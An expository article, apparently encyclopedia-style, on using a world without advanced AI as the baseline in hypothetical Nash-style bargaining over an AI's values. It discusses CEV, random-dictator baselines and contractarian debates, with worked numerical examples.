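# A World Without Advanced AI as the Baseline for Hypothetical Bargaining over AI Values

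## Bargaining over an AI's values and the role of a baseline

A no-AI baseline is a reference point for judging what an advanced AI may do. It is the position each person would be in if nobody ever built advanced AI. Some proposals would have an AI carry out the bargain that all the people it affects would strike, excluding any outcome that leaves someone worse off than this baseline. The bargain is hypothetical, so the AI or its designers must work out what the parties would accept. The idea draws on writing about whose wishes a very powerful AI should serve, and on bargaining theory, the part of economics and game theory that studies how parties divide the gains from cooperating.

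### Asking what everyone would want

The designers of a sufficiently powerful AI could write their own values into it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) argued that they should not, and proposed that the AI act on what humanity as a whole would want. One of his reasons was fairness, since programmers are ordinary people with no claim to a larger vote than anyone else. Another was that designers could make mistakes. A short list of principles omits most of what people care about, and an AI that followed the list faithfully would override whatever was missing. Moral views also change. Many Americans of 1800 would have recoiled from the America of 2000, and the values of today's designers may differ as much from those of their descendants.

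Yudkowsky also wanted to give people no reason to fight over the AI. Suppose a man called Dennis believes he should own the world. Few third parties would advise the programmers to obey him, if advisers may not name themselves as the beneficiary. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a restatement last updated in 2023, Yudkowsky recasts this as a problem of winning support. Alice cannot win Carol over to an AI that serves only Alice unless Carol expects Alice's wishes to match her own better than Bob's do, and once people compare wishes this way, they may as well include everybody. This argument has force among people who still need one another's support. Someone who already controls the AI can ignore it, which leaves only the appeal to fairness.

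People can agree on a procedure while disagreeing about its result. Two physicists who put the mass of the electron at 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams would each object to an AI built with the other's figure or with a compromise between them. They could still accept an AI that weighs the evidence by a method they both accept. Yudkowsky hopes that people with different values can similarly agree on a procedure for consulting everyone.

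Consulting people involves working out what they want, which may differ from what they request. In an example from Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His *extrapolated volition* is what he would want if he knew more, had considered more arguments and understood himself better, and here it is box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and justifies it by saying that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If Fred understood his motives, he would reject the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing among the things Fred wants.

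The further the extrapolation goes, the harder it becomes for the actual person to recognise the result as his own, which Yudkowsky calls *distance*. Fred would accept the correction about the boxes at once, but other corrections might take years of education to follow, and he might never understand some of them. Yudkowsky thinks a person helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily accept, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. He would let an AI go further, but not the first one that anybody builds. The restatement reserves the scheme for designers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target.

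Yudkowsky calls the whole scheme coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. "Coherent" means that the AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they do not. For example, nearly everyone would want to avoid being killed by a machine, so the AI could act on that wish, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so it would leave that choice to them. The AI would consider how strong preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and settled preference in 10% of humanity might cancel a minor and confused one in 60%.

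An AI can reasonably hold back when people disagree about pizza, but this is less obviously reasonable when they disagree about the allocation of resources or political power, because inaction also favours somebody. Such conflicts need a rule. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Thomas Cederborg, 2025) describes a version of CEV that resolves them by negotiation. Each person has a delegate, and the delegates bargain over what the AI will do. This makes the question of whose values the AI should serve a bargaining problem, of a kind that economists have studied since 1950.

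### The bargaining problem

John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can gain by cooperating in more than one way and who must settle on one of them. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, gives a compact statement of the model. A bargaining problem has two ingredients:

- a *feasible set* of utility combinations. A party's utility is a number that represents that party's preferences, and each combination lists the utilities that the parties would get from some outcome open to them, lotteries included;
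- a *disagreement point*, written d, which lists what each party gets if they reach no agreement.

Write u_i for the utility that party i gets from an outcome and d_i for the same party's utility at the disagreement point. Among the feasible outcomes that leave neither party below d, the *Nash bargaining solution* is the one that maximises the product of the gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

With more parties, the product has one factor for each. Nash and Roth both consider only problems in which every party could gain. This assumption is mild for two people with goods to trade, but strong for billions of people with preferences about one another. If even one of them cannot gain, the product is zero for every outcome that leaves nobody below d.

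Nash laid down conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proved that only the product rule meets them all. Roth's formulation has four conditions. Changing the units of one party's utility scale must not change the outcome. Deleting options that the parties would not have chosen anyway must not change it either. If the problem looks the same from both sides, the parties must gain equally. They must not settle on an outcome when both would prefer another feasible one.

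The condition about units is convenient for a bargain among strangers because nobody has to decide whether one person's gain is larger than another's. Doubling every number on one party's scale doubles every product and leaves the maximum where it was. If the rule multiplied raw utilities, however, adding a constant to one party's numbers could move the maximum. Subtracting d prevents this because the rule then measures everyone's gains from the disagreement point.

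Nash illustrates his solution with a swap between Bill and Jack, who have a few possessions and no money. At the disagreement point, each keeps what he owns. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his utility scale and Jack gains 5 on his. The product of their gains is 60, and no other swap gives a higher product. Because the two scales are arbitrary, Bill's larger number does not mean that he got the better deal.

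A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, relative to a stated baseline. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no feasible change from it would be a Pareto improvement. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied two parties who bargain over the policy of a single AI, and he points out that Pareto optimality alone guarantees little. An AI that serves one party with no regard for the other is Pareto optimal, since any concession to the neglected party would make the favoured one worse off, but no two nations would agree to build it. Critch adds that a workable agreement must also take account of each party's best alternative to an agreement.

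Roth's paper gives the baseline an even larger role. It replaces the condition of Pareto optimality with the requirement that each party end up strictly better off than at d, keeps the other conditions, and reaches the same solution. Together with those other conditions, this requirement is enough to rule out agreements that waste possible gains.

Maximizing the Nash product is one of several ways to choose a bargaining outcome. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that a different set of four axioms yields a different unique solution for two parties. Mathematics alone therefore doesn't require a designer to use the Nash product, and it doesn't determine the baseline either.

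A bargain among extrapolated people would also leave out gains that exist only because somebody is mistaken, as another of Critch's examples helps to show. A robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's sensors will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that the tint will be green. They could split the cake evenly, or they could bet on the tint, with Alice taking the whole cake if it is red and Bob if it is green. Both prefer the bet, because each expects 27 from it and would get only 20 from half the cake. But at least one of them is badly wrong about the sensors. Extrapolated versions of Alice and Bob would know the facts and agree on the odds. Their expectations from the bet would then add up to 30, so they could not both prefer it to an even split.

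### How the baseline changes the result

To isolate the effect of the disagreement point, suppose Ada and Ben are dividing 100 units of some good, and each person's utility equals the units they receive. If neither gets anything without an agreement, then d = (0, 0), and the Nash solution is the division with the largest product of shares, which is 50–50, with a product of 2,500.

Suppose now that only the baseline changes, so that without an agreement Ada would have 10 and Ben 30. The product to maximise is (u_A − 10)(u_B − 30). Ben gets whatever Ada does not, so this equals (u_A − 10)(70 − u_A), which peaks halfway between 10 and 70, at u_A = 40. Ada therefore gets 40 and Ben 60. Each gains 30 over the baseline, so the product is 900. An even split would give gains of 40 and 20, for a product of 800.

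| Baseline (Ada, Ben) | Nash solution (Ada–Ben) | Gain for each |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 50–50 | 50 |
| (20, 20) | 50–50 | 30 |
| (10, 30) | 40–60 | 30 |
| (10, 60) | 25–75 | 15 |

Ada's share is (100 + d_A − d_B) / 2. Raising both baselines equally does not change the split, and each unit by which Ben's baseline exceeds Ada's moves half a unit from her to him. Ada and Ben gain equally over their baselines, but this is not true of every bargain. Nash showed that both bargainers make the same profit when money can serve as the measure of utility for both, but the swap between Bill and Jack has no such common measure.

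The table also shows that a baseline can change which outcome the Nash solution selects and can exclude some outcomes altogether. With d = (10, 30), an even split would still leave both Ada and Ben better off than no agreement, but it is no longer the Nash solution. With d = (10, 60), an even split is excluded because Ben would receive 50 when he could have had 60 without an agreement. Someone could accept the exclusion of outcomes below the baseline and still prefer a rule other than Nash's for choosing among the rest.

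Critch notes that a party to a real negotiation may exaggerate its baseline to extract concessions. If Ada could persuade an arbitrator that she would have had 30 without an agreement, rather than 10, her share would rise from 40 to 50.

Nash's model assumes that neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so the result of disagreement is fairly clear. Bill and Jack each keep their own things. Advanced AI does not fit this assumption. If Critch's two nations fail to agree, each may rush to build its own system, in an arms race that leaves both with less time for safety. A bargain that used this outcome as its baseline would favour whichever nation had less to lose from the race.

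The negotiating version of CEV starts from a different baseline, the random dictator, in which one party chosen at random decides the outcome. Cederborg objected that this baseline gives outsized power to people who sincerely want to harm others. Yudkowsky accepted in a 2023 note that the objection is correct and is sufficient reason not to use this baseline. Perfect knowledge of what everyone wants would not have removed the problem, because the baseline itself causes it.

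A baseline need not be a forecast of what would happen if talks broke down. The philosopher David Gauthier, for example, excluded from it any advantages that people gain by making others worse off. David Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) suggests measuring improvements from a situation with no superintelligence. How would using a world in which nobody ever built advanced AI as the baseline affect the bargain and the people whose lives it would shape?

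## How the no-AI guarantee enters the bargain

The case for using a no-AI baseline in this kind of bargain rests on a few lines David Dalrymple published in August 2023 and a comment he added in May 2024. They imply a procedure, though he did not spell it out step by step. The baseline could also enter the bargain in other ways, with different results.

### Dalrymple's proposal

Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* describes thirteen problems and how a research plan called Safeguarded AI would solve each of them, if the plan is feasible. The thirteenth concerns *pivotal processes*, which are uses of AI drastic enough to prevent an AI catastrophe. Dalrymple argues that anyone who proposes one has an ethical obligation to make it "as close as possible" to a fair Pareto improvement for all citizens, both in their own judgment and on an impersonal view of well-being. He also gives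 the practical reason that engineers and governments need to feel good about what they are working on and to cooperate without hiding their goals.

He proposes accepting differing models and specifications from all the stakeholders and searching for a Nash bargaining solution "with respect to the random dictator policy". The negotiating version of CEV uses the same baseline. The lottery that picks the dictator serves as the disagreement point, and nobody has to hold it. Each party works out what it could expect from the draw and rejects any agreement that offers less.

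The lottery gives everyone some bargaining power. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg points out that even a large majority would have to negotiate with a small minority, because the minority might win the draw. Yudkowsky rejected the baseline because people who sincerely want to harm others could demand almost everything in exchange for giving up their chance of winning.

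When Cederborg raised the same objection to Dalrymple's list, Dalrymple, who posts online as davidad, replied that the dictator who won the draw could only choose among Pareto improvements over a baseline of "no superintelligence". A dictator who wanted to hurt heretics could not order it, since the heretics would be worse off than if there were no superintelligence.

This restriction is a form of the *no-AI guarantee*, the rule that an AI may bring about only outcomes that are at least as good for every party as the no-AI baseline. It is stricter than "as close as possible", which allows some people to end up worse off. The feasible outcomes that satisfy the guarantee make up the *permitted set*. A Pareto improvement must also make at least one party better off, so the guarantee differs only in permitting outcomes that every party ranks equal to the baseline.

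Dalrymple proposed a narrower bargain than the one in CEV. His proposal would keep a superintelligence in a box, extract only plans for bounded tasks with finite time horizons, and leave the harder problem of CEV until later. Cederborg considers the same filter as a repair to the negotiating version of CEV, in which the delegates bargain over everything the AI will do. The comparison is much more demanding there, because judging an AI that acts indefinitely means estimating the whole future of a world without superintelligence, while judging a one-year plan for supplying clean water only means estimating how that year would have gone without it.

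Dalrymple went on to direct a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), lists bargaining among the open problems, including which mechanisms could best handle irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances and preferences. Applicants are left to choose the mechanism, and therefore the baseline. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) still sorts research by Dalrymple's thirteen problems, but it lists only four research agendas under fair pivotal processes, compared with 29 under the problem of AI goals that fail to carry over to new situations. Most of the procedure for using the no-AI guarantee is still unspecified.

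### Filtering outcomes and measuring gains

Nash's model uses a single point both to filter outcomes and to measure gains. Cederborg insists on separating the two. He calls a baseline used to filter outcomes a *Pareto baseline* and one used to measure gains a *negotiation baseline*.

In the earlier division of 100 units, with a baseline of 10 for Ada and 30 for Ben, the filter alone permits every division from 10–90 to 70–30, and only measuring gains from the baseline narrows these to 40–60.

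In Dalrymple's clarified proposal, the no-AI world filters and the lottery measures. A designer could instead use the no-AI world for both jobs, or use it only as a filter and choose among the remaining outcomes by some rule other than Nash's. These three constructions need names:

- the *confined-dictator bargain* filters by the no-AI world and then bargains from a random dictator who must choose within the permitted set;
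- the *direct bargain* uses the no-AI world itself as the disagreement point;
- a *filtered rule* removes everything outside the permitted set and applies some other method of choice to the rest.

The confined-dictator bargain is the closest to what Dalrymple wrote. Written out in full, it has five steps:

1. Work out how good the no-AI world would be for each party.
2. Discard every feasible outcome that leaves any party below that level.
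3. For each party, find the remaining outcome that it would choose as dictator.
4. Give each of those choices the same probability and calculate every party's expected utility from the lottery.
5. Choose the permitted outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over those expected utilities.

The fourth step already gives some protection. Every outcome in the lottery leaves each party at or above the no-AI baseline, so each party's expected utility from the lottery is too. No party accepts less than its expected utility from the lottery, so any agreement also meets the guarantee, at least in expectation.

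In his 2023 comment, Dalrymple asks for a bargain relative to the random dictator, which makes the lottery a fallback. Someone could instead read him as making the lottery winner's choice the final outcome, but an actual draw would waste possible gains whenever all the parties would prefer some compromise to the gamble.

The direct bargain is simpler because it has no lottery, but it departs from Nash's model in another respect. Once an advanced AI exists, parties who fail to agree cannot return to a history in which nobody built it, so the no-AI utilities serve only as a standard for dividing gains. By contrast, an AI could carry out the confined lottery if the permitted set contained at least one outcome, but Cederborg denies that it would for any large group of people.

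### The same division under each construction

When utility equals units received, as in the earlier examples, the confined-dictator bargain and the direct bargain give the same answer. With the baseline of 10 and 30, Ada as confined dictator would take 70 units and leave Ben 30, while Ben would take 90 and leave Ada 10. On average Ada gets 40 and Ben gets 60, which is also the split the direct bargain selects. The lottery therefore preserves Ben's advantage from the no-AI world, because his higher baseline limits what Ada could take as dictator and so lowers her expected share.

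The constructions can differ when a party values each extra unit less than the last. In another invented example, Ada receives x units and Ben receives y, with x + y = 100. Ada's utility is √x and Ben's is y. In the no-AI world, Ada would have had 4 units and Ben 19, so their utilities would have been (2, 19).

The filter requires √x to be at least 2, so Ada must receive at least 4 units. It also requires y to be at least 19, so she can receive at most 81.

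The direct bargain maximises (√x − 2)(y − 19). Writing s for √x, so that y = 100 − s², the product becomes

(s − 2)(81 − s²)

Setting its derivative to zero gives 81 + 4s − 3s² = 0, and the positive solution is s = (4 + √988) / 6, or about 5.905. Ada's share is s², so she gets about 34.9 units and Ben gets 65.1.

For the confined-dictator bargain, the lottery comes first. As dictator, Ada would take 81 units, which gives utilities of (9, 19). Ben would take 96, which gives (2, 96). With equal chances, the expected utilities are (5.5, 57.5), so the product to maximise is

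(s − 5.5)(42.5 − s²)

Its derivative is zero when 42.5 + 11s − 3s² = 0, and the positive solution is s = (11 + √631) / 6, or about 6.020. Ada gets about 36.2 units and Ben gets 63.8. Both prefer this to the lottery, since Ada's utility is 6.02 instead of 5.5 and Ben's is 63.8 instead of 57.5.

Both constructions use the same filter, so the difference of about 1.4 units comes from the baseline against which gains are measured. At the direct bargain's solution, giving Ada one more unit would raise her utility by about 0.08. Measured from the no-AI world, this would increase her gain by about 2.2% and reduce Ben's by the same proportion, so the product of their gains is at its maximum. Measured from the lottery, Ada's gain at the same division is about 0.4 and Ben's is about 7.6, so one more unit would increase hers by about 21% and reduce his by about 13%. The product therefore keeps rising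 as units move to Ada, until she has 36.2.

The lottery has this effect because it gives Ada and Ben each half of the largest gain the filter allows. Ada could gain at most 7 over her no-AI utility and Ben at most 77 over his, so the lottery gives them gains of 3.5 and 38.5. The direct bargain gives Ada 56% of her largest gain and Ben 60% of his. Bargaining from the lottery brings these shares closer together, to 57% and 58%.

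In this example, replacing the direct bargain with the confined-dictator bargain makes only a small difference. Removing the filter can make a large one. Without it, Ada as dictator would take all 100 units and so would Ben, which gives expected utilities of (5, 50) and a Nash solution in which Ada gets about 36.9 units. Now suppose that Ben would also have the AI torment Ada if he became dictator, and that this would reduce her utility to −30. He cares about it so little that his own utility stays at 100 for practical purposes. Ada's expected utility from the unrestricted lottery falls to (10 − 30) / 2 = −10, and the product becomes

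(s + 10)(50 − s²)

The Nash solution now gives her about 3.8 units, less than the 4 she would have had without AI. She loses about 33 units because Ben might have acted on a mild preference for tormenting her. The filter removes that option, so her share under the confined-dictator bargain is 36.2 units whether or not he would like to torment her.

### Other rules inside the filter

A designer can keep the filter and replace Nash's rule with one of many alternatives. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain over the baseline. In the example, that fraction is about 58%, and Ada gets about 36.5 units. This rule uses the no-AI world both as a filter and to measure gains, but other rules need it only for the filter. An even split, for instance, passes the filter here because both parties get more than they would have without AI.

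| Rule | Ada's units | Ben's units |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictator, no filter | 36.9 | 63.1 |
| Confined-dictator bargain | 36.2 | 63.8 |
| Direct bargain | 34.9 | 65.1 |
| Filter, then equal fractions of the largest gain | 36.5 | 63.5 |
| Filter, then an even split | 50 | 50 |
| Filter, then the largest total utility | 4 | 96 |

The last row comes from maximising √x + y. After her first quarter of a unit, Ada gets less utility from additional units than Ben would, so this rule would leave her almost nothing if the filter did not require that she get at least 4. The result depends on how the utilities are scaled. Multiplying all of Ada's utilities by 20 would not change her preferences or either of the Nash bargains, but this rule would then give her 81 units, the most the filter allows.

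Cederborg examines two other rules without a filter. A *Condorcet* rule selects any option that would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote. If 51% of people agreed about everything and thought it would be mildly nice to hurt the other 49% as much as possible, an AI following this rule would do so. Adding the no-AI filter would stop the majority from pushing anyone below the baseline, but the majority could still take all the gains and leave the minority where it would have been without AI.

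Cederborg's other case is an AI that rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance and adds them up. Someone who gives the highest possible utility to one outcome and the lowest to every other could outvote billions of people with more ordinary preferences. A filter would block that person's favourite outcome if it left anybody worse off than in the no-AI world, but would allow it if it left everyone level with that baseline. The guarantee sets a minimum for each person, and the rest of the distribution depends on the rule the designer adds.

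### What the constructions need to know

All three constructions require a judgement about how good a world that never happened would have been for every party. The filter requires the least detail, because it depends only on whether each party would like each feasible outcome at least as much as the no-AI world. A filtered rule such as the even split requires no further information about that world.

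The direct bargain depends on how much better each outcome would be than the no-AI world, because those differences enter the Nash product. The no-AI world therefore has to be on the same utility scale as the outcomes the AI could bring about. Knowing that Ada prefers 30 units to her no-AI position is enough for the filter, but the direct bargain also requires knowing whether her no-AI utility is 2 or 4.

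The confined-dictator bargain needs the filter's comparisons, the outcome each party would choose as dictator, and every other party's utility for that outcome. It does not need the numerical size of each party's gain over the no-AI world. With billions of parties, finding each one's choice would take billions of searches through the permitted set, and some searches would have no unique answer. For example, someone who wanted only a quiet house and a garden might be equally content with many different futures for everyone else, but the one chosen would affect everyone else's expected utility from the lottery. The procedure therefore needs a tie-breaking rule, which Dalrymple's comment does not include.

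The confined-dictator bargain needs less information about the no-AI world, but it is no less sensitive to mistakes about that world. Suppose Ben's no-AI utility in the example is really 29, and the designers have underestimated it by 10. Correcting the mistake reduces Ada's share from 34.9 to 31.1 units in the direct bargain and from 36.2 to 32.2 in the confined-dictator bargain. In the confined-dictator bargain, Ada could then take only 71 units as dictator, so the lottery is worth less to her and more to Ben. Both results move by about 4 units, even though neither is near the limits of the permitted set. An even split would remain at 50–50.

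Designers must also decide whether the filter applies to a gamble as a whole or to each of its possible results. In the original lottery between Ada and Ben, without any wish to torment, the winner takes all 100 units. Its expected utilities are (5, 50), so both would prefer it to the no-AI world, with utilities of (2, 19), but it would leave one of them with nothing. A filter applied only to expected utilities would permit this gamble, while one applied to each result would reject it. Dalrymple's example of the heretics favours the stricter reading, because it rules out hurting them even if a different winner of the draw would have treated them well.

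## Why compare with a world that has no AI

A disagreement point is usually the outcome if talks fail. Failed talks would not bring back a world without AI, so using that world as the baseline needs a separate defence. Contractarian philosophers, who explain moral and political rules as terms that self-interested people would accept, have argued about a similar choice of baseline since the 1970s. Their arguments apply to AI only with some adjustment.

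The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes a difficulty in choosing the starting position for an agreement. A theorist who builds fairness into it has already assumed some of the morality that the agreement should produce, but leaving fairness out may lead to what John Rawls called "to each according to his threat advantage". The first problem matters less to the designer of an AI, who doesn't have to derive fairness from self-interest. The second is more serious, because advanced AI may let some parties make far worse threats than they could before.

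### Baselines taken from what would really happen

The economist James Buchanan began with what people would get if they made no agreement. In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he imagines two people on separate islands, each living as well as his tastes, abilities and surroundings allow. He then considers how they would interact without any law. According to an Econlib essay on his theory, people in this anarchy waste resources, and even lives, attacking one another and defending themselves. The result is a "natural distribution", from which they can negotiate a constitution that avoids this waste.

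That distribution may be very unequal. Lemieux (2014), in *Something Troubling in James Buchanan's Theory*, quotes Buchanan as accepting this and adding that people may have to make one-sided transfers before they can settle who owns what. Applied to AI, this would mean that a developer about to win a race could expect payment for stopping.

John Harsanyi, another economist, started from the threat point, where each party carries out the threat that most improves its bargaining position. A threat can be worth making even if carrying it out would hurt the person who makes it. In the earlier division of 100 units, with a baseline of 10 for Ada and 30 for Ben, Ben gets 60. Suppose he can threaten to do something that would leave Ada 30 units worse off and himself 10 worse off. The disagreement point falls to −20 for Ada and 20 for Ben, and the Nash solution gives Ben 70. If Ada believes the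 threat, Ben gains 10 units without having to carry it out.

Some research on conflict between AI systems also uses a strategic baseline. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off than their original strategies would have. For example, two AI systems might replace a fight with a less destructive contest that each is as likely to win as it was the fight. This approach is attractive because the parties don't have to agree about what is fair and none of them loses bargaining power. But this also means that a party that got its bargaining power by threatening others would keep it.

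### Gauthier's proviso

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejected both Buchanan's starting point and Harsanyi's. He argued that what each party brings to the bargain, which he called the *initial bargaining position*, must exclude any advantage that people gain by making others worse off. He called this condition the *proviso* and derived it from Robert Nozick's interpretation of John Locke, who held that people who take land or goods for themselves must leave "enough, and as good" for others.

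Gauthier judges whether someone is worse off by comparing their situation with no interaction. A farmer who diverts a stream away from his neighbour's field leaves her worse off than if he had never been there, so he cannot count the extra water as his own when they bargain. But if he declines to lend her his plough, she is no worse off than she would have been without him. Ben's threat against Ada does not count in their bargaining, because carrying it out would leave her worse off than if they had never met.

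Gauthier also claims that self-interested people have reason to accept the proviso. He thinks cooperation without it tends to be unstable because it depends on ideology, entrenched historical factors and differences in technology. Differences in technology matter most for AI. People who accept poor terms because someone else has better machines may want to reopen the deal once they have such machines too. But this gives the stronger party a reason to offer better terms only if the weaker party is likely to catch up.

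Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, sets out another argument for a non-coercive baseline and then criticises it. Suppose two people each get 3 if neither prepares to prey on the other, and 2 if both do. If the bargain starts from anarchy, someone who prepares alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1, so both prepare and each gets 2. If the baseline excludes gains from predation, someone who prepares alone leaves both with 2, so neither has a reason to prepare.

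Koons replies that an anarchic baseline does not have to depend on how heavily people have armed themselves. A society could instead estimate how each person would fare in an anarchy where nobody had invested in attack or defence. Naturally strong people would still do better in the bargain, but arming would not improve anyone's share.

The same reasoning applies to an AI race. If a bargain starts from the likely result of the race, a developer can improve its share by building faster. The no-AI baseline removes this incentive if developers expect it to govern the eventual bargain. It won't affect a developer who expects to choose the AI's values alone. Using an imagined contest between parties who had invested nothing in AI as the baseline would also remove the incentive, so the argument supports ignoring investments in AI, but not the no-AI world in particular.

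The no-AI baseline is close to Gauthier's proviso applied to one technology, but it leaves in place everything people would do to one another without that technology. For example, a dictator who would have stayed in power without AI keeps his power under this baseline, whereas Gauthier's proviso would exclude whatever he had gained by oppressing his subjects.

The proviso also restricts what each party does, whereas the no-AI guarantee restricts outcomes. *Bargaining, Justice, and Justification* (1988) describes a loophole in the proviso, in which two people take turns hosting dinner parties and each gives the other a chance to extort money from another, unsuspecting guest. According to the essay, neither of them violates the proviso. If they used an AI to do this, the no-AI guarantee would rule it out because the guest would end up worse off than in a world without AI, and no one would need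 to determine which of them was responsible.

This difference matters when several developers are racing. If one of them had stayed out, the others would have built advanced AI anyway, so each can claim that its own participation left nobody worse off. The no-AI baseline is a world in which all of them stayed out, so comparing with it removes this excuse.

### If the talks fail

In *Getting the Baseline Right*, Viminitz (2016) agrees with Gauthier that it would be irrational to comply with a division that makes one worse off, but uses a different baseline. Gauthier compares the division with what would have happened if the negotiators had never met, while Viminitz compares it with what would happen if they failed to agree. Viminitz says this distinction is often a matter of life and death.

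For example, suppose two armies meet at a mountain pass. Both would have gone home safely if they had never met, but now they must either reach an agreement or fight. A general who rejects any terms that leave his army worse off than if they had never met may send his soldiers into battle over an outcome that is no longer possible.

Talks over an AI are in the same position, since failure could set off the arms race that Critch describes. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* lists great power conflicts and AI "flash wars" among the possible results of failed negotiations. On Viminitz's view, the disagreement point should reflect dangers like these.

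Viminitz's argument is about what a party has reason to accept, so it has less force for people who have no power to refuse. If two governments negotiate over an AI that will affect everyone, most people will have to live with the result, whether or not the governments reach an agreement. A designer could care about protecting these people even if the governments would settle without protecting them.

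A strategic baseline is also hard to fix, because what happens after talks fail depends on how the parties behaved during them, unless something protects the fallback from the negotiation. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) gives the example of a business negotiation in which one side makes an unacceptable threat. The other side might call the police, whereas after an ordinary disagreement both would have gone home. Critch notes that Nash wrote about this limitation in 1953.

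Critch suggests looking for that protection in the boundaries between agents, such as skin, a fence, a firewall or a national border. A party with a strong physical boundary can withdraw behind it and use the resources it has there. If the boundary is weak, a social convention may protect it. Where no such convention exists, Critch asks whether the agents would have agreed behind a *veil of ignorance*, before any of them knew which position they would occupy, to respect one another's boundaries.

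Under a fallback based on boundaries, everyone would be left alone if bargaining failed. Like the proviso, this fallback would give Ben no credit for his threat against Ada. Unlike the no-AI world, it is something people could in principle still bring about. But advanced AI may make boundaries hard to defend, and Critch himself describes the risk of human extinction from AI as largely a question of whether boundaries hold, including those around bodies, minds, territories and cyberspace. Cederborg doubts that everyone would agree to respect boundaries even behind a veil of ignorance, because someone who believes in a duty to punish heretics would not want to shelter them. Boundaries also provide little guidance on who should get resources outside all of them, such as those of other planets, which may be a large part of what an AI would have to divide.

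### The case for the no-AI baseline

A defender of the no-AI baseline can accept Viminitz's prediction of what would happen if talks failed and still reject that outcome as a standard of fairness. Suppose a company's lead in AI would let it dominate everyone else if they reached no agreement. A strategic baseline would give the company a larger share because of that lead, but the no-AI baseline would not.

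The no-AI baseline also removes the bargaining value of threats that only AI makes possible. If someone could threaten to use an AI to torment millions of people, bargaining from a threat point would reward that person according to how much the victims wanted to avoid the torment. Nobody could make that threat in the no-AI world. Threats that people can make without AI, such as nuclear war, remain part of the baseline.

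The strongest argument for a no-AI baseline concerns people who never agreed to the risk. Suppose a man sets fire to a house and then offers to sell the owner water. Buying the water leaves the owner better off than letting the house burn, but worse off than before the fire. Similarly, starting the bargain from an AI race means treating danger as the bystanders' normal condition and counting their rescue from it as a benefit. The no-AI baseline is the position they would have been in if nobody had put them in danger. Using it fits the principle that people who impose a risk on everyone should leave nobody worse off as a result.

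### Three possible bargains

An invented example illustrates these arguments. Ada and Ben now each represent a country, and each country's utility equals the units it receives. Each would have 40 units if nobody had built advanced AI. They can race to build separate systems, or agree to share one and divide the resulting units however they like. The last two columns give the Nash solution with each baseline as the starting point.

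| Situation | No AI (Ada, Ben) | Race (Ada, Ben) | Units to share under an agreement | Split from the no-AI baseline (Ada–Ben) | Split from the race (Ada–Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A race hurts both | (40, 40) | (30, 10) | 120 | 60–60 | 70–50 |
| Ada would win a race | (40, 40) | (70, 10) | 120 | 60–60 | 90–30 |
| AI leaves less to share | (40, 40) | (20, 10) | 70 | None | 40–30 |

When a race would hurt both countries, either baseline leads to an agreement that satisfies the no-AI guarantee. Ada gets 10 more units under the race baseline because she would lose less than Ben if they raced. She would prefer that baseline, but even an equal split gives her twice what she could expect from racing.

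If Ada would win the race, a bargain with the race as its baseline gives Ben 30 units, which is more than he would get from racing but less than he would have if nobody had built AI. The no-AI guarantee rules out this outcome, but the equal split that replaces it gives Ada only 60 units, and she could get 70 by refusing. This is the compliance problem we would expect from Viminitz's argument.

The designers could keep the guarantee and give up the equal split. Divisions from 70–50 to 80–40 give Ada at least as much as the race and leave Ben no worse off than without AI. If Ada and Ben bargained from the race but could choose only divisions that kept the guarantee, they would settle on 80–40. Ada would get all the gains over the no-AI world, but she would have a reason to sign. If she expected more than 80 units from the race, no division could both satisfy her and keep the guarantee.

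Gauthier argues that people should refuse to deal with anyone who holds out for more than a fair share. As Koons explains, Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found a flaw in this answer, because each person does better by leaving the refusing to others. In one of Koons's illustrations, two people get 2 each if both insist on fair terms and 1 each if neither does. If only one insists, he gets 0 and the other gets 3. Koons proposes that people who insist on fair terms should also refuse to deal with anyone who accepts unfair ones. If enough people did this, everyone would have a reason to join them.

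A boycott might restrain a developer who depends on other people for chips, electricity or staff. But the 70 units Ada expects from the race should already allow for any boycott the others could organise. If she would still get 70 after a boycott, the threat of one cannot make the equal split attractive to her.

Koons also argues that the choice of baseline matters less as the number of parties grows. In his account, no one can claim so much that the others would be better off cooperating without that person. In a large society, one more participant usually adds little, so the parties have less to bargain over. This argument is much weaker when one party controls an AI that nobody else can match, because the others cannot replace its owner and may be unable to exclude her.

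The bottom row of the table shows the most serious problem with the guarantee. Ada and Ben would have had 40 units each without AI, but an agreement now leaves them only 70 to share, perhaps because they must spend heavily on protection from other people's AI systems. No division can give both of them 40, so an AI that follows the guarantee cannot implement any agreement. If it does nothing and the race goes ahead, Ada gets 20 and Ben gets 10, whereas an even split would have given them 35 each.

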